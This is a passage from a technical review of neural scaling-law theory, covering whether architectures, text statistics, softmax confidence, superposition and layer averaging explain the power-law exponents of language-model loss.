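The lower value applies when the network learns little of importance beyond the first gap. The term ρ(1+q) comes from the first missing component, whose power alone is about N^(−ρ(1+q)). With q = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, the exponent can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40. The same target can therefore have quite different exponents, even for networks that would eventually learn all of it.

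Wang also collects published comparisons, with conflicting results. Tay and others trained ten language-model architectures in the same way and found that their ranking changed with scale. Two curves with the same exponent and irreducible loss never cross, so the changes in ranking suggest that the architectures differed in at least one of the two, unless their curves were not yet power laws. In another comparison, a transformer that ran its middle layers twice improved faster with compute than one that ran them once. But the two also differed in width and attention settings, so the repeated layers may not be the cause.

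Volkova and others found that separate exponents for each optimiser were hard to estimate reliably. Their forecasts were more stable when they used the same exponents for every optimiser and fitted only how efficiently each one used data and parameters. This is a good reason to prefer shared exponents when data are scarce, but it does not show that the exponents are equal.

### Cases that do not fit

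The condition fits the older evidence if the networks in those studies could all learn much the same structure and the resources they needed to do so differed by constant factors. The effect of changing the parametrisation is harder to explain. The maximal update parametrisation, which preserves feature learning in wide networks, adds no knowledge of the data, yet Barkeshli and colleagues measured a larger size exponent with it on web text, 0.50 instead of 0.35.

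The data exponent moved the other way, from 0.51 under the standard scheme to 0.41 under maximal update. Putting both pairs into the formula for α_C gives compute exponents of 0.21 and 0.22, so the rate of improvement with compute hardly changed. The main difference was in how best to divide compute between model size and data. Under maximal update, the best model size grew as C^0.42 and the best amount of data as C^0.58, whereas under the standard scheme the two grew at nearly the same rate.

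Even that difference may come from the larger batches and longer sequences in the standard runs, which took a tenth as many steps for the same amount of text. Barkeshli and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and cite an earlier study in which maximal update lowered the loss by only about 1 per cent.

The size exponents in chemistry are also hard to explain. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh suggest that built-in symmetry lets a network express more with fewer parameters, which would explain their results but not the opposite result that Brehmer and others found. The two studies used different tasks, and no theory yet predicts which tasks should favour which architecture.

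Saying that an architecture has a larger exponent because it learns some structure efficiently is circular if the larger exponent is the only evidence of that efficiency. The random hierarchy model avoids this problem because its formulas use only the grammar and the way each network shares its weights. For molecules, nobody has calculated the exponents in advance.

Wang proposes a test that would avoid the problem in trained networks. Researchers would choose two tasks, each favouring a different one of two systems, and measure which parts of the target each system has learned at small scale. From these measurements, they would predict which system has the larger exponent on each task. If the measurements differ clearly but the exponents do not, the explanation is wrong. So far Wang has only reanalysed published training curves, which cannot test the idea.

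For text, current language models may not differ enough for architecture to matter. Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-2 that encode word positions differently, and a model in the style of Meta's LLaMA. In all three, the loss fell with the length of the context at nearly the same rate. The researchers take this rate to be a property of the text, but all three models are transformers and so represent only a narrow range of architectures.

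## Can the statistics of text predict the exponent?

If the data determine the exponent, we should be able to calculate it from measurements of the text. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, states that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data distribution than on architectural details, and that current theory only partly explains this. Kernel theory can predict exponents from data, but only for networks with fixed features, whereas language models learn their features during training.

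### Learning items in order of frequency

The simplest models treat knowledge as a list of separate items, a few common and most of them rare. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, considered a learner that only memorises. Each example contains one item, which is item i with probability p_i, and the learner gets it right only if that item appeared in the training set. An item is missing from D examples with probability (1 − p_i)^D, so the average error is

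L = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)^D

Suppose the frequencies follow a generalised Zipf's law, p_i ∝ i^(−(1+a)), with a above zero. Items with a frequency well above 1/D have almost certainly appeared. These are roughly the first D^(1/(1+a)) items, and adding up the frequencies of the rest gives

L ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 1, 10,000 examples cover roughly the 100 most common items, and slightly less than 1 per cent of new examples contain an unseen item. Quadrupling the data halves that share.

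Other frequency distributions give other curves. If there are only m items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. Hutter concluded that power laws are universal only in a weak sense, because most distributions over infinitely many items lead to an exponent of 1. The small exponents of real networks need a heavy tail like Zipf's. A hierarchy of rules does not produce a power law by itself either. In the random hierarchy model, where all rules are equally likely, a classifier's error follows an S-shaped curve centred on v·m^L examples, according to *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025).

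*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces memorised items with skills and facts, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used ones first. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters learns a number of quanta proportional to N, and the size exponent α_N is a. If every quantum needs the same number of relevant examples, the data exponent α_D is a/(1 + a), as in Hutter's model. Brill's clusters at the critical density have the same pair of exponents with a = 1.

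Eliminating a gives a relation that needs no knowledge of the quanta:

α_D = α_N / (1 + α_N)

The original Chinchilla exponents roughly agree with this model, which predicts α_D = 0.25 from α_N = 0.34, close to the fitted 0.28. The refit exponents disagree with it, because α_N = 0.35 predicts α_D = 0.26 but the fitted value is 0.37, and in this model the data exponent can never exceed the size exponent. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to settle the question.

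They also built a task with known quanta. Each input selects one of 500 subtasks, and the network must decide whether the three bits assigned to that subtask, out of 100, contain an odd number of ones. The i-th subtask occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−1.4), so a = 0.4. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The exponents matched the predictions less well. For training time, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the model assumes.

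For language models, the team had to infer the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar loss gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same skill. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered list. A size exponent of 0.083, measured on the Pythia models, implies that group sizes should fall with rank as a power of −1.08. The measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agreement is weak evidence, because powers of −1.08 and −1.24 correspond to size exponents of 0.08 and 0.24. On the artificial task, where the true power was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1.

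Word frequencies cannot substitute for these hidden frequencies. Enoch and Dohmatob found that word frequencies in real text fall nearly as 1/i, which would make a and both exponents about zero. A theory of text therefore needs another measurable statistic.

### How more data lengthens the usable context

Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) use two such statistics for natural language. They start from the idea that a model with little training data can use only the last few tokens to predict the next one, and that more data lets it use tokens further back.

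Let L_n be a model's loss when it predicts the next token from the previous n. It cannot fall below H_n, the entropy of the next token given those n tokens, which is a property of the text. Longer contexts make the next token easier to predict, so H_n falls as n grows. The first hypothesis is that it falls as a power:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The second statistic is the correlation between tokens n positions apart. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, take the probability that one follows the other at distance n, and subtract the probability expected if they were independent. The results form a large table, and its largest singular value measures the strength of the strongest pattern in it. The second hypothesis is that this strength also falls as a power:

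‖C(n)‖ ∝ n^(−β)

A training set of D tokens gives only an estimate of the table, with random errors of about 1/√D. A model can detect a pattern at distance n only if it rises above this noise, so it needs

n^(−β) > 1/√D, or D > n^(2β)

up to constant factors. The greatest usable distance, called the prediction horizon, is therefore

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

Tokens beyond the horizon do not help. If the model uses everything within the horizon well, and the longest context it accepts is much longer than n*, its loss at most positions is about H_n at n = n*. Substituting the horizon into the entropy law gives

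L − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

so α_D = γ/(2β). The exponent is larger if the entropy approaches its limit quickly as the context grows (large γ), and smaller if correlations fade quickly (large β), since each extension of the horizon then takes more data.

The derivation assumes that the model learns to use tokens within the horizon quickly. Suppose that, once the data pass the threshold n^(2β), the part of the benefit from distance n that the model still misses shrinks as (n^(2β)/D)^δ. The possible benefit at distance n is the drop in entropy from one more token, about n^(−γ−1). Adding up the missed benefits from distance 1 to n* gives a total that falls as D^(−δ) if δ is below γ/(2β), and as D^(−γ/(2β)) if it is above. In general, then,

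α_D = min( δ, γ/(2β) )

Only the second value depends on the text alone. The first depends on how well the architecture learns. The team expects this first value to be the limit for shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count word sequences.

### Two collections of text

The team tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not get H_n by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n. Instead, they trained models on more and more text until L_n stopped changing at small n, and fitted γ to those values.

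| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Data needed to double the horizon | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Fall in loss when the horizon doubles | 20 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Predicted α_D = γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured α_D, 5 smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
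| Measured α_D, 8 smallest datasets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured α_D, 12 smallest datasets | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The last three rows give 95 per cent intervals from fits to the learning curves. For TinyStories, the predicted exponent, 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185, lies inside the first two intervals but above the third. The fitted exponent should decline for the largest datasets, because they bring the horizon close to the models' maximum context length. For WikiText, the prediction, 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141, lies inside the first interval and slightly below the second, a gap well within the prediction's uncertainty.

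Most of the models followed the design of GPT-2, with 98 million parameters for TinyStories and up to 600 million for WikiText. The team checked that larger models did no better, so the amount of data limited performance. They also trained for many passes and tuned the learning rate, weight decay, number of passes and batch size, though less thoroughly for the largest datasets. The measured exponents are therefore true data exponents, unlike those from a single pass, which also reflect training time.

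A second test uses the separate curves for each context length. According to the theory, the n-th token back starts to lower L_n when D reaches about n^(2β), and L_n levels off at a height proportional to n^(−γ). Plotting n^γ·L_n against D/n^(2β) should therefore make the curves for every n overlap. For GPT-2-style models, they collapsed onto nearly one curve on both datasets. The collapse was visibly worse with β outside its measured range, or with γ outside 0.31 to 0.34 for TinyStories and 0.23 to 0.30 for WikiText. This is stronger evidence than a single matching slope, because many curves have to line up at once.

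LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves collapsed best with β at about 0.65, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.25, but their actual learning curve was compatible with 0.185. The team did not explain the discrepancy.

The error bars also limit the conclusions we can draw from the comparison. Almost all of the uncertainty in the predictions comes from β, and the WikiText prediction is only 1.8 of its standard errors below the TinyStories one. The measured exponents differ more clearly than the predicted ones. The theory should apply to any text, but the comparison covers only two datasets. And γ is not entirely independent of the networks, since it comes from their losses. The team reduced this concern by checking that L_n fell with n in nearly the same way in other kinds of model, including Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of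 looking back at each token, and infini-gram, which counts matching passages.

### Raw loss and excess loss

The theory describes the excess loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both γ and α_D to the whole loss. The link between the two exponents still holds. If the loss at D tokens equals the entropy at the horizon, lengthening the horizon by a given amount lowers both by the same percentage, however much of the loss is irreducible. The slope of the loss against data is then the slope of the entropy against context length, divided by 2β.

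These values hold only for the range tested, because exponents fitted to the total loss shrink as the loss approaches its irreducible level. The values are also not comparable with exponents for the excess loss, such as the Chinchilla law's 0.28 or its refitted 0.37.

The same issue affects the team's test of fast learning. They examined the losses of one model on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, using only datasets at least ten times larger than the threshold for each context. They subtracted the best-fitting limit from each loss and found that the remainder fell faster than D^(−0.185) in every case. This supports the assumption, but the comparison is biased towards it, because subtracting a limit raises a fitted exponent and 0.185 comes from losses with nothing subtracted.

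### Re-encoding the text

A theory based on entropy and correlations implies that superficial changes to the text should not affect the exponent. Renumbering the vocabulary, for instance, changes neither H_n nor the strength of any correlation, so γ, β and the predicted exponent stay the same.

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Meta-Scaling Laws* that any reversible transformation of the data leaves the size exponent, the data exponent and the irreducible loss unchanged, because a predictor for the original data works equally well on the transformed data once the transformation is undone. Transformations that destroy information should raise the loss, because the model needs more data for the same precision, which increases the coefficient of the data term, and because it can no longer reach the original irreducible loss.

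For transformers trained on WikiText and two collections of web pages, OpenWebText and C4, reversible transformations of the text gave almost the same curves as the original. Merging tokens flattened the curves and made them level off. Similar experiments on images and speech gave the same pattern.

The results support the view that the exponent is a property of the information in the data, but the proof shows only that an equally good predictor exists. It does not show that a network can learn that predictor from the same number of examples. For example, encrypting every document with one fixed key is reversible, but no ordinary language model would learn to predict the encrypted text well. The claim therefore holds only for transformations that the network can easily undo.

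### Beyond a few tens of tokens

In the experiments on TinyStories and WikiText, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The evidence for WikiText is weaker still, because the team estimated γ from the first three points of the entropy curve. Correlations in WikiText follow two different power laws, and the team used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens, the range that contained the horizon. They ignored a localised peak at about 10 tokens, which fits neither power law.

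Current language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. If β stayed at 0.94, 100,000 times as much data would lengthen a horizon of 30 tokens to about 14,000. But the change of slope in WikiText is a reason to doubt that one value of β applies over that range.

The entropy law has better support at long distances. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) used four language models to estimate how much information one stretch of text gives about the next stretch of equal length. If H_n approaches its limit as n^(−γ), this information should grow as n^(1−γ). The estimates grew as a power of the length over three orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off. The exponents were 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers, which correspond to γ between 0.34 and 0.44.

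These values are somewhat higher than the 0.265 and 0.325 from WikiText and TinyStories. Part of the difference may come from the texts. Another part may come from the irreducible loss, which cancels out of the information between two stretches of text but lowers an exponent fitted to the whole loss. With β at about 0.9, the higher values would give an excess exponent of 0.19 to 0.24. To match the 0.28 to 0.37 of the Chinchilla fits, γ would have to be between 0.50 and 0.67. Measuring γ, β and the excess exponent on the same large collection of text would be a much stricter test, but nobody has done this yet.

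### Power laws from data without any

All these theories derive a power law in the loss from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the data must have one. They generated sequences by random walks on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, and trained a transformer to predict the next node. Each step of a walk follows one of the current node's links, chosen with equal probability. In the main experiment, the links joined randomly chosen pairs of nodes.

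These sequences contain no power laws. The number of links per node stays close to the average of 13, so no node is very common or very rare, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially. The team trained two-layer transformers of different widths on walks of 50 steps, using each walk once, and kept the best of three random initialisations.

The loss still followed power laws, with an exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. To check the shape, the team also fitted exponential curves. These had about 7 times the squared error of the power laws for model size and 24 times for data. Other graphs gave similar results:

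| Graph | Power law in the data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 links | No | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 8,192 nodes, 53,292 links | No | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| The same, with unequal link probabilities | No | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 8,192 nodes, 49,131 links, with a few highly connected nodes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million links | No | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| The same, with unequal link probabilities | No | 2.17 | 0.85 |

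In the fourth graph, both the number of links per node and the node frequencies follow power laws. This made almost no difference to the data exponent. Graph size affected the exponent much more, although the power-law fits were worse for the largest graph.

A power law in the amount of data is unsurprising, because estimating any finite table of probabilities by counting eventually gives an exponent of 1. But this does not explain why the transformers' data exponents differ from 1, or why the loss falls as a power of model size. Frequency-based models do not explain these results either. If all items are about equally common, a network that learns a number of them proportional to its size N should improve linearly with N until it has learned them all.

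Barkeshli and colleagues trained every model in a comparison of sizes for the same number of steps, and they suggest that larger models may find good solutions in fewer steps. They also point out that small models may fall short because training fails to find a good solution, not because they cannot represent one. In that case, a better training method for each size could remove the power law in N. Power laws might also develop in the networks' internal activations, which the team did not examine.

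### From word pairs to real text

The team made the data more like language in stages, from word pairs to text sampled from small one-layer and two-layer transformers, and then to real web text. The estimated irreducible loss fell from 5.40 for word pairs to 4.04 for the one-layer samples, 3.81 for the two-layer samples and 3.18 for real text, as tokens became more predictable from their context.

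Across this series, the size exponent of two-layer networks fell from about 1 to 0.5. Nearly all of the drop came at the first step, when the next token began to depend on more than just the previous token. Samples from the four-layer transformer gave nearly the same results as those from the two-layer one, perhaps because a two-layer network cannot capture the differences between them.

The data exponent stayed near 0.5, falling by only 0.14 in all. This decline may not be due to the data alone, because changing the parametrisation, sequence length and batch size on the same web text moved the exponent by 0.10.

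The random-walk experiments show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. The exponent may still depend on the data. In the graph experiments, the size exponent ranged from 0.67 to 2.44 with the same kind of network, and in the language series it halved.

They also do not contradict the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which gives a reason for the difference between walks and text. In a random walk, the next node depends only on the current one, so H_n stops falling at n = 1 and a longer horizon would not reduce the loss. All of the excess loss comes from imperfect use of the nearest token, which is the part that δ describes. The same is true of word pairs. In text, more distant tokens also carry information, and if a network learns to use each distance quickly enough, the loss is limited by the horizon instead.

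That may not be the limit in large language models, and some rival explanations do not involve the text. Language models use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities, both in their output and in the attention layers that select earlier tokens. In the toy models of *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 whenever a softmax layer has to learn sharply peaked probabilities, even without power laws in the data.

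## Do large language models share fixed exponents?

If a softmax can produce a power law by itself, the text may have little influence on the exponents of large language models. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, make the strongest case for this view. They propose that current models belong to one universality class, in which the loss is

L = L_∞ + A_t/t^(1/3) + A_w/w + A_ℓ/ℓ

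Here t is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), w is the width and ℓ is the depth (the number of layers). Data and architecture can change the coefficients and L_∞, but not the exponents 1/3, 1 and 1.

This claim is stronger than the variance-limited laws, which fix an exponent only when the growing resource is not the bottleneck. Here time, width and depth are the bottlenecks, and in most theories of that case the exponent depends on the data. Each term in the formula comes from a separate paper and has its own mechanism.

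### Time: one-third from confident predictions

Logits are the scores that a softmax converts into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by x, the odds between them are e^x to 1. Finite logits never give complete certainty, so a model that has to learn confident predictions must keep increasing its logits.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this process in a one-layer student network that learns from a teacher with the same architecture. When the student's weights started at zero, they soon aligned with the teacher's and then mostly grew in magnitude. The researchers therefore assumed that the student already ranks the tokens correctly and that only the overall scale of its logits, s, still changes.

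Suppose the teacher is practically certain of each answer, and let s·u be the difference between the student's two highest logits. The loss on that input is about log(1 + e^(−su)), which is negligible unless u is below roughly 1/s. Only inputs where the two leading tokens nearly tie still contribute. If p(u) is the probability density of u across inputs, the average loss is

L ≈ ∫ p(u) log(1 + e^(−su)) du ≈ (π²/12) · p(0)/s

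The slope of this loss with respect to s is proportional to 1/s², and gradient descent changes s at a rate proportional to the slope. Hence

ds/dt ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3)

Halving the loss requires logits twice as large, which takes eight times as much training.

The data affect the result through p(0), which changes only the coefficient. But the derivation requires p(0) to be above zero, so the text must contain contexts where two continuations are about equally likely, such as "dog" and "cat" after "my favorite pet is a". If such near-ties were rarer, with p(u) rising from zero in proportion to u, the same derivation would give an exponent of 1/2.

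The law also holds for only part of training. It does not hold at the start, because the softmax is nearly linear when the logits are small. Later, if the teacher's logits have a finite scale s*, the formula needs an extra factor of (1 − s/s*)², which is 0.81 when the student has reached a tenth of the teacher's scale and 0.25 when it has reached half. After that, the loss falls exponentially.

Liu and colleagues tested whether power laws in the data change the time exponent by giving the teacher's weights or the inputs a range of power-law spectra. The exponent stayed near 1/3. When they removed the softmax and used squared error, the exponent for inputs with eigenvalues i^(−(1+a)) became a/(1 + a), the value kernel theory gives for a generic target.

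Liu and Gore also evaluated saved checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they fitted the exponent freely, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. After they subtracted each model's own limit, the four curves nearly coincided. A second open family, OLMo, behaved similarly.

The output logits in Pythia at first grew at about the rate the simple theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, they then stopped growing while the loss kept falling with an exponent of 1/3. Liu and colleagues suggested that the weights were rotating instead of growing. They saw the same behaviour in their toy model with weight decay but could not derive it.

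### Attention and noise

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (September 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the softmax functions in the attention heads that select earlier tokens. In Pythia-12B, the logits of some attention heads kept growing roughly as t^(1/3) late in training, while the output logits did not.

The same exponent can arise in a hidden layer because the argument does not depend on the exact loss function. Once s is large, only near-ties contribute to the loss, and they make up about 1/s of the inputs. The paper proves that any loss that changes smoothly with the probabilities, and is zero only for a perfect match, is therefore proportional to 1/s.

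To test the role of attention, the team trained a 160-million-parameter model to match the logits of an already trained copy, using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The output logits soon stopped growing, but the logits in some attention heads kept growing, and the last part of the loss curve again had an exponent near 1/3. The output layer therefore cannot be the only cause of this exponent. The experiment is weaker evidence that attention causes the law in ordinary training, because it used one small model and a different loss.

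These derivations leave out the noise from small-batch training. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, included it for a one-layer classifier and did not assume that the student was aligned with the teacher. With a constant learning rate, both the loss and the error rate fall as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of steps. If the learning rate instead decays as t^(−κ), with κ below 1, the exponent 1/3 becomes (1 − κ)/3 for the loss and (2 + κ)/6 for the error rate. For κ = 1/2, these are 0.17 and 0.42.

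The exponent of 1/3 therefore applies to t, not directly to steps or tokens. In a single pass through the data, the number of tokens D is proportional to t only if the batch size, peak learning rate and schedule shape stay the same. Liu and Gore argue that well-tuned runs come close to this, so they replace the time term with A_D/D^(1/3). They conclude that training may be limited by the number of steps rather than the supply of text, so repeating data could help more than the usual data laws suggest.

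### Width: overlapping features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute the width term to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Their toy network compresses a long list of features, most of them inactive, into w numbers and is trained to recover the list from them. Feature i is active with probability proportional to i^(−(1+a)).

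Weight decay controls how many features the network represents. With strong weight decay, superposition is weak, and the network represents only about the w most frequent features. The loss is then the combined frequency of the features it leaves out. For a above zero, this loss scales as w^(−a), so the exponent depends on the data. If the frequencies do not follow a power law, neither does the loss.

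The result changes when the team reverses the weight decay so that it pulls every feature's vector towards length 1. All the features then share the space, and their directions overlap. A direction is a list of w numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the squared overlap of two random directions is 1/w on average. When one feature is active, the network wrongly detects a little of every feature that overlaps with it. This error is proportional to the overlap, so the squared error is proportional to 1/w on average.

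A cleverer arrangement cannot avoid the problem. Among n directions in w dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(n − w) / (w(n − 1))

For 1,000 features, this lower bound is 0.019 in 50 dimensions and 0.009 in 100. Doubling the width roughly halves the bound, regardless of how often each feature occurs.

In the experiments, the exponent stayed near 1 for many frequency distributions, including some that were not power laws. It rose to about 2a when a was above 1/2, so even strong superposition does not fix the exponent for very uneven frequencies. The team explains the value 2a by a limit on how many directions can keep their overlaps small, about w²/2, which leaves the rarer features with larger errors. If the two kinds of error simply added up, the smaller exponent would eventually dominate, but the measured exponent was the larger one, a rule the team could not derive.

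For word frequencies in real text, *a* is near zero, well inside the range where the exponent is 1. In four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps between the output vectors of different tokens fell roughly as 1/w, where w is the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as w^(−0.91 ± 0.04). But wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so this exponent describes the combined effect of width and depth.

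Overlapping vectors do not always lead to a fixed exponent, since the word vectors in Enoch and Dohmatob's bigram model also overlap, yet its width exponent depends on the word frequencies. Those vectors are random and untrained, whereas a language model can learn to arrange its vectors. The 1/w law therefore depends on what the network learns as well as on the geometry.

### Two different 1/width laws

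The superposition law has the same exponent as the variance-limited law but applies under opposite conditions:

| | Variance-limited law | Superposition law |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Data | Width |
| Conditions | Width far above the number of examples | Plentiful data and far more features than dimensions |
| Source of the error | Chance differences between random starts | Overlap between feature directions |
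| Effect of averaging many networks | Removes the random part, often most of the gap | Leaves an error that only greater width reduces |

Averaging should help somewhat in the superposition case too, because different networks arrange their features differently. But the toy network's output passes through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so overlaps can only raise an inactive feature's output, and these errors do not fully cancel between networks. For random directions and no bias term, averaging any number of networks would leave at least 1/π (about a third) of this squared error, and the remainder would still fall as 1/w.

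### Depth: layers with similar roles

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a network could use its layers. Each layer could build on the previous one to represent a higher level of structure, as in the random hierarchy model. The layers could also be small steps along a smooth path from input to output. Or they could all compute similar, imperfect versions of the same transformation, so that their errors partly cancel.

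The third possibility is easy to analyse because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose each of ℓ layers contributes 1/ℓ of the required change and makes an independent error proportional to 1/ℓ. These errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total error is proportional to √ℓ/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. The loss depends on the square of this error, so it falls as 1/ℓ.

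Loss would fall much faster with depth ℓ if the layers took steps along a smooth path. Each step of length 1/ℓ would then follow the path to within an error of order 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their total falls as ℓ^(−3/2) and the loss as 1/ℓ³. In toy networks with 6 to 48 layers, trained to imitate a 128-layer teacher, the exponent started near 1 and approached 3 as training converged when all the teacher's layers were the same. It stayed near 1 when the teacher's layers were independent.

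The team then looked for signs of each behaviour in Pythia. In the model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the internal state by similar small amounts for 99.6 per cent of tokens. In deeper models each layer changed it less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive changes were only weakly related, which does not suggest a smooth path. This evidence favours averaging, but the team could not exclude other mechanisms with the same exponent. Groups of layers could also have different roles, with averaging inside each group.

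Peng, Liu and colleagues suggest in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (2026) why the layers might behave alike. In their main task, a small transformer is given a list of labelled inputs and must predict the average label of the two inputs most similar to a new one. Softmax attention can focus directly on the relevant inputs, and every layer can do so in much the same way. The reducible loss fell with depth roughly as 1/ℓ for every data spectrum they tried. Without the softmax, extra layers barely helped on this task, and the depth exponent on an easier task depended on the spectrum.

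Peng and colleagues split the loss of a network with ℓ layers into two parts:

L = S + (A − S)/ℓ

Here A is the average squared error of one layer's prediction, and S is the average product of two different layers' errors. S measures the error that all layers share, which averaging cannot remove. The 1/ℓ law holds because A and S settled to constants as the networks became deeper. However, in the main version of the model every layer reads the same unchanged context, so the design itself makes the output an exact average of ℓ predictions, as the theory requires. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar signs of the law, but the team has no clear theory for them.

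### Consequences for model size and compute

A transformer has about 12w²ℓ parameters, not counting its embedding. For a fixed number of parameters N, the sum A_w/w + A_ℓ/ℓ is smallest when

w/ℓ = A_w/(2A_ℓ)

The best width and depth therefore each grow as N^(1/3). Doubling both multiplies the number of parameters by eight and halves the size-dependent loss, so α_N is 1/3.

With α_D also equal to 1/3, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow as C^(1/2), and the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6). Halving the excess loss therefore takes 64 times the compute. The compute exponent of 1/6, or about 0.17, is close to the Chinchilla values of 0.15 in the original fit and 0.18 in the refit.

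In Liu and Gore's fit to the Chinchilla runs, A_w is 381, A_ℓ is 2.98 and A_D is 1,084. For Chinchilla, which has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an excess loss of 0.18. About 0.10 of this comes from limited training, 0.05 from width and 0.04 from depth. The best ratio of width to depth is about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the excess loss by less than 5 per cent. This would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape hardly mattered.

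### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values in the main fits and adjusted only the coefficients and the limit. A good fit of this kind shows that the predicted exponents are acceptable, but not that the data require them. As a check, they also let the exponents vary:

| Models | Runs in the check | Time or data exponent | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Size exponent |
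|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | – | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pythia | Checkpoints of 4 models | 0.31 to 0.37 | Not fitted | Not fitted | Not fitted |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | Not fitted |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 | 0.349 ± 0.009 | Not fitted | Not fitted | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The time exponent has the best support, because each Pythia model provides a whole training curve. The evidence for the width and depth exponents is much weaker. The Pythia analysis estimates three constants from only six models, with widths from 1,024 to 5,120 and depths from 16 to 36 layers. The Farseer models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so they cannot separate the width and depth terms. Only the Chinchilla runs test both exponents, and the depth exponent has an uncertainty of 20 per cent.

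Liu and Gore left out the Chinchilla runs with the least data and the Farseer runs with the highest loss because they expected the law to hold only after enough training. They chose the number of exclusions that gave the smallest standard errors for the fixed-exponent formula. This rule tends to keep runs that agree with the formula, so the check with free exponents, which uses the same runs, is not fully independent.

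This selection may have had a large effect on the Farseer results. Videau and colleagues fitted an additive law to the whole collection and got exponents of 0.27 for size and 0.24 for data, with an irreducible loss of 0.45. Liu and Gore removed a fifth of the runs and got 0.30 and 0.35, and their fixed-exponent fit has an irreducible loss of 1.54. On the Chinchilla runs, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues had earlier got a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, which is lower than the later estimate of 0.34 by four times the stated uncertainty. The exponents therefore depend on the details of the fit more than the error bars suggest.

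The additive form also implies that extra data helps models of every size equally, whereas Videau and colleagues found that larger models generally gain more. Liu and Gore expect their terms to be additive only for large, well-trained models.

The agreement with the compute law adds little evidence, because Liu and Gore found the lowest loss for each compute budget by fitting curves that already assumed the exponent 1/3, and then compared the results with C^(−1/6). The best model size grows as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer. This growth is a better test, but only of whether the size and data exponents are equal.

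### Early and late training

Cagnetta and colleagues measured data exponents of about 0.14 on Wikipedia text and 0.18 on TinyStories, and predicted both from the statistics of the text. To reconcile these values with 1/3, Liu and Gore propose that the theories describe different stages of training. In their account, a model's output probabilities are fairly flat early in training and the softmax is nearly linear, so the exponent depends on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the exponent settles at 1/3.

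The toy models make such a change plausible, since the data's spectrum sets the time exponent in a linear network but not in one with a strongly non-linear softmax. The earliest Pythia checkpoints also do not fit the one-third curve, but this shows only that early training is different. Nobody has yet shown that a large model's exponent depends on the statistics of its text early in training but not later.

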